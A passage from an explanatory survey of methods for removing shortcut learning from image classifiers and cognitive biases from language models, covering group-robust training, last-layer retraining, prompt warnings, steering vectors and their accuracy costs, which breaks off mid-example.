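At first this didn't work reliably, because a large network can memorise its training set. The ordinary network already labelled all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training, so every group's loss was close to zero and there was little left to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, both kinds of training gave the same worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

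Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, group-robust training reached 84.6% on the worst group of birds. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every example does best on average by getting the rarest cases wrong. They also added a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group, because small groups are easier to overfit. It is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. After further tuning, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4%.

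A simpler remedy, drawing training examples equally often from each group, scored 88.0% on the birds. But on sentence pairs where words like "never" served as a shortcut for spotting contradictions, it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group-robust training scored 77.7%.

The main drawback is that someone has to identify the shortcut in advance and label it in every training image. The labels can be rough, though. For the face images, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for whether the person wore lipstick, and added labels for four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

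### Training alongside a model that knows only the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, took a different approach, called ensemble debiasing. They first train a deliberately naive model that sees only the shortcut. Then they train the main model as its partner, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label c and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

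p̂(c) = p(c) × b(c) / Σₖ p(k) × b(k)

Here p is the main model's output and b is the naive model's. Training reduces the loss of the combined output p̂ but changes only the main model, which is used alone at test time.

The birds illustrate Clark and colleagues' idea, though their experiments didn't use them. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, and a model that sees only the background assigns 95% probability to the kind that usually lives there. A main model that has learned nothing assigns 50% to each kind. For a waterbird over water, the combined prediction then gives the correct answer 95%, so the main model has little left to learn. For a waterbird over land, the combined prediction gives the correct answer only 5%, and the main model would have to assign it 95% by itself to raise the combined figure to 50%, so it gains most by learning about the bird.

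In the cleanest test, the researchers added a marker to a set of sentence pairs, and the marker indicated the correct label 80% of the time. When they made the marker random, an ordinary model labeled 69.4% of the pairs correctly and the debiased model 76.3%. A model trained with random markers got 78.9%, so debiasing closed roughly 70% of the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained with random markers.

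Multiplying the two models' probabilities is strictly justified only if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second marker that indicated when the first was unreliable. In those cases the main model overcorrected, giving the label suggested by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. It had learned during training to offset the shortcut model's contribution, and it still did so at test time, when the shortcut model was no longer used.

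To fix this, the researchers let the main model learn how much weight to give its partner's predictions on each example, which raised the figure from 22.5% to 34.5%. They also tested this version on questions about pictures where the usual answers differed between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What sport…?" was tennis in training and skiing in the test. Accuracy on these questions rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, compared with 39.9% for the plain product. Adding a penalty that kept the main model from ignoring its partner's predictions raised accuracy to 52.1%, but the researchers chose the strength of that penalty using the test set, so this last figure is probably optimistic.

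Gains on the HANS test were modest. The product raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, and simply giving more weight to the training examples that the naive model got wrong did slightly better, at 69.2%.

### Refitting the last step

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which weighs those numbers to choose a label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked which of the two caused the failure on birds.

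Networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. For a network trained without any mismatched images (waterbirds on land or landbirds on water), accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. So the networks trained with backgrounds had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

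That suggests a fix that takes little compute. You train the network as usual, freeze the feature extractor, and replace the last layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Because the background doesn't predict the label in this set, training doesn't push the new layer to rely on it.

The table compares the three approaches. Its entry for ensemble debiasing uses the planted marker, and the figures in the third column are for sentence pairs with random markers.

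| Method | Average accuracy on the usual mix | Accuracy where the shortcut fails | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training (birds) | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% | The background of every training image |
| Ensemble debiasing (sentence pairs) | 86.5% → 81.3% | 69.4% → 76.3% | Enough to build a model that uses only the shortcut |
| Last-layer retraining (birds) | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% | The background of a small set of images |

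The final figures are more informative than the gains, because a badly tuned baseline can make a method look far more impressive. Both rows for birds start from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same images, but their starting figures for the worst group differ by 11 points. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' other experiments, ordinary training scored as low as 6.7% because they stopped it after a single pass through the data.

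Retraining the last layer can only help if the network has already learned the relevant features. It worked less well in an extreme case where a very simple cue always matched the label and the core feature was a small photograph of a car or truck. It also only slightly reduced reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on the restyled images from Geirhos and colleagues raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with the 81% they got by training the whole network.

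### Methods that don't need group labels

Often nobody knows what the shortcut is. Some methods look for it in the network's mistakes, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all of these methods, at the time, still used group labels to choose their settings. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) avoids group labels even when choosing settings.

Their method starts with images that the network has not trained on, since it gets nearly all of its training images right. For the label "waterbird", it collects the waterbirds that the network labelled correctly and the landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds. Whatever these images share inside the network can't be what makes a bird a waterbird, but it is enough to produce that answer. It may well be water. The method finds a small set of directions in the network's features that captures this shared part, then retrains the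 last layer to minimise

λ × (loss on the full features) / (loss on the shared part alone)

where λ is a constant that sets the balance. The new layer therefore has to be right when it sees everything and wrong when it sees only the suspected shortcut.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy. For the middle row, the researchers retrained the last layer on the same kind of held-out images but balanced only the labels, because they had no groups to balance.

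| | Birds | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| Last-layer retraining without group labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

Average accuracy on the birds also rose, from 93.3% to 95.0%. But most of the improvement on the birds and X-rays seems to come from refitting the last layer on fresh images, and finding the shortcut seems to add much only on the faces. Zheng and colleagues also report that the method still helped when they replaced the learned directions with random ones, which makes it less certain that the method works by identifying shortcuts.

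Group labels no longer make a large difference, at least on the birds. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% without them, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists 93.5% for a method that uses them. It is much harder to do without retraining as well. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a trained network as it runs, without group labels, and raises worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%.

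### Learning from a clean teacher

Medical datasets can contain many shortcuts, and hospitals rarely record them consistently. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) reasoned in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that finding a few clean images might be easier than labeling every shortcut in a large collection.

They trained a "teacher" network on a clean fifth of the data and a "student" on the rest, to which they had added an artificial shortcut. The student had to predict the correct labels and also match the teacher's predictions, both at the final layer and at several earlier ones. Matching at earlier layers matters because different shortcuts show up at different depths. Faint noise across the whole image made a network overconfident in its earliest layers, while a small square did so mainly in the later ones.

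Boland and colleagues measured the remaining bias as the gap in detection rates between sick patients whose images fit the shortcut and those whose images conflict with it. A gap of 1 means the network detects every patient in the first group and none in the second. These are the gaps for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays when the shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images.

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Student with clean teacher | No shortcut in training |
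|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Square in a varying place | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The teacher removed most of the bias, but much less of it when the shortcut was noise. Group-robust training did surprisingly badly, given how well it works on bird images. This may not have been a fair test, because Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning them to their data, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that the method depends heavily on regularisation.

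The method doesn't need shortcut labels for the large dataset, but someone still has to pick clean images for the teacher. That was easy here because the researchers had added the squares and noise themselves. In a hospital, someone would have to notice the shortcut before they could choose images without it.

### Unlearning a background

Vision-language models can make a related error, reporting an absent object because the picture shows its usual surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove such associations. In one version of the method, the researchers collect pictures of an object without its usual surroundings and pictures of the surroundings without the object. They then finetune the model to keep reporting the object in the first set and to stop reporting it in the second.

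With this method, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 44.9% to 79.6%, while its average accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.9%. Ordinary finetuning on data derived from the same birds raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1% but cut average accuracy to 81.3%. The main benefit of unlearning over finetuning was therefore preserving average accuracy.

The unlearning was incomplete. When the researchers showed a model an object's usual surroundings without the object, it still reported the object in about 12% to 23% of cases, down from 56% to 65% before unlearning. On the researchers' test of objects and contexts, the worst-group accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B rose from 47.5% to 59.2%, which is still poor.

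### Traces that debiasing leaves behind

A model can stop acting on a shortcut and still carry information about it. Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov tested for this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), using probes, which are small classifiers used to read a piece of information from a model's internal values. Debiasing made the shortcut easier to read with probes, whereas erasing it should have made it harder. The more strongly a method had pushed a model away from the shortcut, the easier the shortcut was to read.

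A model may have to detect a shortcut before it can correct for it, as Clark's overcorrecting model did when it subtracted its partner's expected answer. Last-layer retraining leaves a trace of the shortcut by design, since it doesn't change the feature extractor. Refitting the last layer on the original skewed photographs would presumably bring the original problem back.

A trace of the background in a classifier isn't necessarily a fault. People also notice the lake behind a duck, and it would be odd to call them biased for that. In judging the classifier's answers, the background matters only if it changes them. But good worst-group accuracy isn't enough evidence that a model can't return to a shortcut after more training.

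### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs often have several. Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). In their UrbanCars test, a network classifies cars as urban or country types, and each picture has two misleading cues, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. They found that suppressing a network's reliance on one shortcut could strengthen its reliance on another.

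A network could switch from one shortcut to another without the engineer noticing. Suppose the background and an extra object, such as a cow or a traffic light, each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. An engineer who knows only about the background balances the data so that the background no longer predicts the label. The extra object still predicts it 95% of the time, whatever the background. A network that switched to using the object would score 95% in every group the engineer checked, and would appear to have no shortcut. Only a test with all eight combinations of car, background and object would reveal the switch.

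Gabbrielle Johnson's argument about proxies for social groups has the same structure. It also reveals a weakness in worst-group accuracy, which is only as reliable as the list of groups used to calculate it.

### Whether larger models rely on shortcuts less

In July 2026, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos) tested whether the problem goes away as models grow, using 194 public models related to CLIP, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without any extra training for the tests, each model chose the caption that best matched the picture.

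The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the larger model or dataset always goes with the better score and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, faces (one shortcut) | Worst group, UrbanCars (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did worse by an average of 4.2 points, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and some differences were large. In one series of four increasingly large models, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4%. Despite the lower average, the UrbanCars results show no dependable effect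 of size in either direction.

The results by group suggest why. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both cues in an UrbanCars picture pointed to the right answer, but only 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong one. Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in both cases.

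In the same audit, models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone. This claim is too strong, because the two averages cover different sets of models. Models trained on MetaCLIP2, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged only 49.7%, so what the curators select for must matter as well.

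With more general captions, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05, which is still weak. The audit included no proprietary models and none above 3.6 billion parameters, so it can't rule out that the much larger systems of late 2026 do better.

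## Experiments in removing cognitive biases from language models

Most methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers require access to the network and some examples in which the shortcut fails. People who use a language model through a chat window usually have neither, so many attempts to remove cognitive biases change only the prompt. Other attempts retrain the model or alter its internal activations while it answers.

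### Warnings

In October 2026 Zaynab Shahid, of the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad, tested whether telling a model about a bias helps it avoid that bias. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) summarises Shahid's paper, *Cognitive Mirrors*. Shahid asked each question twice, once on its own and once after a short warning that explained the relevant bias and asked the model to avoid it. The analysis covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B.

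A high anchor produced estimates 1.9 times as large as a low anchor did with the plain questions, and 1.6 times as large with the warning. This difference was large enough to matter but not statistically reliable (p = 0.15), and with only ten scenarios per bias, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The warning showed no sign of reducing the framing effect. Describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 with it.

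Warnings don't help people much either. Anchoring persists even when experimenters warn participants about it, according to the psychology review in *CogBias*. More specific instructions can work better. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty. Asking the students to be unbiased made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

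Likewise, CFA Institute's researchers reduced framing bias more by putting both views in the prompt than by explaining the bias. But an instruction that works on people may not work on models. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* tested two instructions first used with human crowd workers. Naming the bias helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but asking what most people would answer did not.

Rewriting a question can also help people more than a warning does. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but flags 10% of healthy people. Many people greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition. They do better when the question gives counts. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive, while 990 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. The chance is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. Counts make the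 base rate harder to overlook, but they also remove a step of the calculation.

### Which biases respond to a prompt

*CogBias*, by Fan Huang and colleagues, was published in April 2026 and covers prompts as well as a deeper kind of intervention. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias:

- judgement biases, such as anchoring and sunk costs, using Malberg's battery
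- information-processing biases, measured by whether the order of two answers affects which one the model prefers
- social biases, measured by whether the model falls back on a stereotype when a question can't be answered
- response biases, measured by how often the model picks the first option in an opinion question

They then added an instruction suited to each family, such as one to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The table shows the change in each family's score, where positive numbers mean less bias.

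| Family | Measure | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Position independence | +40.5 |
| Social | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Information processing | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Judgement | Accuracy | −4.4 |

Position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is how often the model picks the first option. Before debiasing, the three models picked the first option about 78% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 36.8%.

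*CogBias* can't show how much of the 40.5-point gain came from the instruction, because the debiased version of a question also shuffled the options. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", and this is the first of three options in the original question. Its position independence is zero. If the options are shuffled at random, the model will pick the option in first position a third of the time and score 0.67, even though its answer is still "get better".

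The drop in accuracy on judgement biases is also hard to interpret. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to a control question without the biasing detail or the debiasing instruction. Telling a model to think carefully might therefore lower the score by changing its answer for reasons unrelated to the bias. The results behind the average also varied widely. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing, but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. The instruction clearly changed the answers, but "backfired" may be too strong a word for its effect.

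### Letting the model decline

A model that suspects a question is designed to bias its answer could decline to respond. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 205 multiple-choice questions, each designed around a particular bias. One prompt asked the model to define cognitive bias and look for it in its own decision. Another named the bias in the question, such as the base-rate fallacy. The researchers tried each prompt with and without an added "not sure" option.

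GPT-4 reportedly reached 93.5% accuracy on the questions it answered when it had both the specific prompt and the option to decline. The published percentages for GPT-4 add up only if the error rates are shares of all 205 questions.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, must answer | 68 | 137 | – |
| General warning, must answer | 140 | 65 | – |
| Specific warning, must answer | 162 | 43 | – |
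| Plain, may decline | 74 | 79 | 52 |
| General warning, may decline | 62 | 22 | 121 |
| Specific warning, may decline | 115 | 8 | 82 |

With the specific warning, the option to decline prevented 35 wrong answers but also 47 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the option improves the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.3 points. A penalty that large is probably reasonable for a medical diagnosis but not for a pub quiz. The general warning led GPT-4 to decline more than half of the questions and get fewer right than it did with no warning.

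Even without the option to decline, the specific warning raised GPT-4's score from 33% to 79%, a much larger effect than Shahid found. One reason may be that a model can work out the answers to many of these questions, so naming the base-rate fallacy hints at which calculation to do. A warning gives no such hint when the model has to estimate an unfamiliar quantity.

Writing the hint also requires already knowing which bias to look for. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the bias, it named the exact type 65% of the time and a synonym or broader category another 15%. Every question contained a trap, so the test doesn't measure whether these prompts make a model see traps in questions that have none.

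### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy, an effect psychologists call "the crowd within". In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tried a version of this on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang prompted the models for five estimates instead of one, with weights that added up to 1, and calculated the weighted average.

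One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked how likely it was that he drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The main experiment included 45 tests that Jhang had specified in advance. Eleven confirmed a predicted effect, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful. After reading that an event had happened, GPT-OSS 120B was less certain of it when it had to give five estimates, presumably because any estimates below 100% pull the average down.

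In a follow-up, asking for several estimates with weights, rather than without them, raised the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between positive and negative framings by 3.88 points. Using the weights to calculate the average changed these figures by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights. A prompt that broke the calculation into short steps brought the error close to its minimum.

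Averaging reduces variance but not bias, so if an anchor pulls all five estimates in the same direction, their average will be off by about as much as each one. Jhang also points out that the model writes all five in a single response, so each can depend on the ones before it. In some human studies, by contrast, people gave their guesses at separate times.

### Hiding the misleading detail

A user who knows which detail is misleading can remove it instead of telling the model to ignore it. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, replaced loaded words with meaningless labels, a method they call hashing. They tested it on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For any events A and B,

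P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In one example, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? The first must be at least as likely, because every artist who likes to read is an artist. But the second seems to fit the description better, and people often choose it.

In the hashed version, person X has the property "cdf14" and may be "b321", or may be "b321" and like to "4l5i". Hashing reduced the rate of the conjunction fallacy across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B. It also helped when models had to count which items occurred together in a table, where expectations about what belongs together can interfere. It did not consistently reduce the number of invented answers.

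Chadimová and colleagues also found that models made the conjunction error less often when they reasoned step by step. That fits the success of Jhang's calculation prompt, but not Kraishan's finding that longer reasoning didn't reduce bias on management vignettes. A model can answer the café question by applying a rule, but few of the vignettes can be answered that way. The conjunction error may also be less common in newer models. A 2026 comparison cited by Jhang found GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

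Hashing works on the café question because the rule holds whatever the words mean. It would be useless for a diagnosis, where the meaning of the symptoms is the evidence. Someone also has to choose which words to replace. The researchers chose them partly from the reasons models gave for wrong answers, so they already knew what had misled the models.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), a model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself, leaving out a detail such as a candidate's race or gender, and then use the copy's answer. The GPT and Qwen models in the experiment usually left out the right details and usually accepted the copy's answer. People can't do this because they can't consult a version of themselves that hasn't seen the detail.

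The copies weren't always blind, because the model sometimes removed a person's gender but left in "he" or "she". At other times it left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

### Training against cognitive biases

Debiasing prompts have to be added every time, and users who don't suspect a bias won't add them. Training could make a model's resistance to bias permanent. The main question is whether a model trained to resist one bias also resists others, or only learns to recognise the kind of question it was trained on.

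*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to try to reduce bias in Qwen3 4B. The training prompts contained social cues, such as a claim that most people chose a particular answer. In ordinary data such a claim is often right, so a model can earn rewards by following it. The researchers made the cue support correct and incorrect answers equally often. They penalised the model for following the cue to a wrong answer, but did not reward it for agreeing when the cue was right.

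This is the same idea as rebalancing the bird photographs so that the background no longer predicts the bird. It is simplest with two options, where a cue that is right half the time carries no information. With four options, such a cue would still be right twice as often as a random guess, so the method would have to rely more on the penalty.

Training improved both accuracy and resistance to the cues. A model trained only on claims about what most people think also became better at resisting appeals to authority and irrelevant distractions. The improvement on distractions is more surprising than the improvement on authority, since appeals to authority and to popular opinion both involve someone endorsing an answer. Neither result shows that the model would resist an anchor or a change of framing, which don't endorse any answer.

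Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, based their training on five interventions that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people. They gave these to three models as worked examples in the prompt, as finetuning data, or as guidance for revising an answer. The two best methods were guided revision alone and finetuning followed by guided revision. In the best case, bias fell by 14.8% on kinds of bias that the training hadn't covered. The work mainly concerns stereotypes, so it is better evidence that debiasing transfers from one social group to another than that it transfers from stereotyping to anchoring.

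A different approach is to keep people's biases out of the training signal in the first place. In preference finetuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers, and β measures how reliably people choose the better one. If A scores 2 points more than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time when β is 1, and about 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

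*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes setting the rationality parameter β separately for each human comparison. A language model first judges how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the choice. The method lowers β when bias seems more likely, so that the comparison changes the reward model less. On two datasets designed to elicit bias, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often, even when a large share of the human choices were biased.

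The method relies on the judging model to recognise biases that it may share. It also corrects only the biases that people's preferences add. Itzhak and colleagues found that a model's biases depended more on its pretraining than on its instruction data, and cleaner feedback would not directly remove the biases that come from pretraining.

### Subtracting a direction

Steering changes a model while it runs, without retraining it. Each layer represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. If these numbers differ consistently when the model is biased, subtracting the difference might reduce the bias.

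*CogBias* calculates the difference from pairs of prompts. For each pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token in a biased condition and a debiased one. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = average of h(biased) − average of h(debiased)

They scaled v to length 1. Then, while the model was answering, they replaced its activations h at one layer with

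h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the steering.

Suppose a model had only two activations at that layer, with averages of (3, 1) in the biased condition and (1, 1) in the debiased one. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. With α = 1.5, subtracting 1.5 times this vector from activations of (2.5, 4) would give (1, 4), which moves the first activation to its debiased average.

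This works as intended only if the two conditions differ in nothing but bias. The researchers learned how hard that is to achieve when they trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In their first attempt, the biased prompt contained a misleading detail, and the debiased prompt contained the same detail plus an instruction to think carefully. The probes could tell the two conditions apart more than 99% of the time.

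The probes' accuracy was suspiciously high. They were nearly perfect even at the earliest layer, where the model has done almost no processing, and they scored 100% on all 30 judgement biases. The researchers concluded that the probes had detected the instruction rather than the bias.

In the second attempt, both prompts included guidance of similar length. For judgement biases, one said earlier examples are often a reliable guide to future performance, and the other said they are not. The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, which the researchers took as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

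But the two prompts still contained opposite instructions, so the probes may have learned only which instruction the model had read. For judgement biases in Llama, the probes' accuracy averaged 99.8% across all 80 layers, which means the probe in the earliest layer was right at least about 86% of the time. High accuracy in the earliest layers had been one of the signs that the first probes were flawed. The steering directions come from the same pairs of prompts, so subtracting one may have the same effect as giving the model the second instruction.

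### What steering cost

Steering cut the bias score, the share of answers that counted as biased, by 26% to 32%. Llama needed a steering strength between 1.6 and 3.0, depending on the family of biases. Qwen needed 3.0 for judgement and information-processing biases, but only 0.3 or 0.4 for social and response biases.

To measure the side effects, the researchers ran 25 general tests of subjects such as medicine, reasoning and common sense. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average, while Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgement biases. These tests used different steering strengths from those that reduced bias the most, as the next table shows.

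| Steering against | Llama: strength | Llama: fall in bias | Llama: capability (points) | Qwen: strength | Qwen: fall in bias | Qwen: capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

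Llama kept its abilities when steering reduced its bias by 5% to 9%, but not when it reduced the bias by 26% to 32%. Qwen's loss was very uneven, with a drop of 50.5 points on one set of medical questions. The averages are also rough because some scores were close to zero before steering, probably owing to format problems, and so had little room to fall.

An earlier, cruder test with ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" suggests that stronger steering can be very damaging. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at strengths of 1.0 and above. In the same round of experiments, strengths between 3 and 8 reduced every bias score to zero, so a bias score of zero does not show that a model can still answer simple questions.

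### Removing a bias or disturbing the model

The most important control replaced the learned direction with 100 random ones of the same length. If the learned direction represented a bias, subtracting it should have worked much better than subtracting a random one. The table shows the change in the bias score at a strength of 1.5.

| Family | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
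|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between the learned and random directions was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three of the comparisons. Directions at right angles to the learned ones also worked about as well. So did a direction learned from the wrong family, which lowered the score by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 for a direction learned from the right family.

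Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a general disturbance of the model. They also argue that the learned directions captured something meaningful, because by their calculation these reduced bias by 1.6% more overall than random directions did. They call this advantage consistent, although random directions did better in three cases.

Disrupting a model can lower its bias score without improving its judgement. The order test counts a model as biased on a pair of answers if it picks whichever answer comes first, both before and after the two are swapped. A model that chose at random would do this for a quarter of the pairs. Without steering, the three models did it for between 30% and 66%, so a model choosing at random, regardless of the answers' quality, would appear less biased than any of them.

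Bias fell at similar rates in Llama and Qwen as the strength increased, even though the two models' directions had almost nothing in common. The researchers saw this as another sign of shared structure. General disturbance would produce the same pattern, since most models lose their usual behavior if pushed hard enough. The lack of similarity between the directions also means little, because two separately trained models would not be expected to use the same position in the list for the same thing.

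Adding the direction instead of subtracting it would be a better test. If the direction represents a bias, adding it should make the model more biased, whereas a general disturbance should lower the bias score either way. Scoring the steered answers against known correct ones would also help, because accuracy should rise if steering has removed a bias but not if it has merely disrupted the model.

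## What is lost when a bias is removed

A network that stops using grass to recognise cows can get worse in three ways. It may miss more cows on pasture, where grass helped identify them. It may do worse on beaches and in other new conditions, even though engineers usually remove a shortcut to improve results there. It may also lose general ability, such as recognising tractors. Similarly, a language model may become worse at writing sensible sentences after a bias is removed.

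If the other evidence is weak, it is hard to remove a shortcut without losing some accuracy where the shortcut still holds. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a bird whose shape favours a landbird by three to one, while the lake behind it favours a waterbird by 19 to one. If both kinds of bird are equally common and the two clues are independent within each kind, the odds of a waterbird are 19 to three, or about 86%. A classifier that ignores the lake will answer "landbird" and be wrong about 86% of the time on such photographs, as long as the birds keep to their usual backgrounds.

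Group-robust training and last-layer retraining each lowered average accuracy on the usual mix of bird photographs by nearly four points. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), methods that balance groups often lower average accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Finetuning them on pictures where a shortcut fails raised their accuracy on other such pictures, including those with kinds of shortcut the finetuning hadn't covered. But it lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures, perhaps because shortcuts had produced some of the right answers there.

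### A feature that adds no information but still helps

Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can raise a model's error even when the core features determine the answer exactly.

In the simplest example, the truth is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + a·z₂, where a is a constant. Because z₁ and z₂ determine s, it adds no information. The learner sees a single training case, z = (1, 0), for which s = 1 and y = 2. Since z₂ is 0 in this case, the learner cannot infer the effect of z₂ from it.

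Many rules fit one case, so the learner needs a preference. Khani and Liang assume that it chooses the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier theory found that a standard training method tends towards such solutions. Without s, the learner has to put a weight of 2 on z₁, for a sum of 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, for a sum of only 2. It then predicts

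z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂

Using s has therefore given the learner a guess about z₂. For a test case of (1, 1), the truth is 4, and the predictions depend on a:

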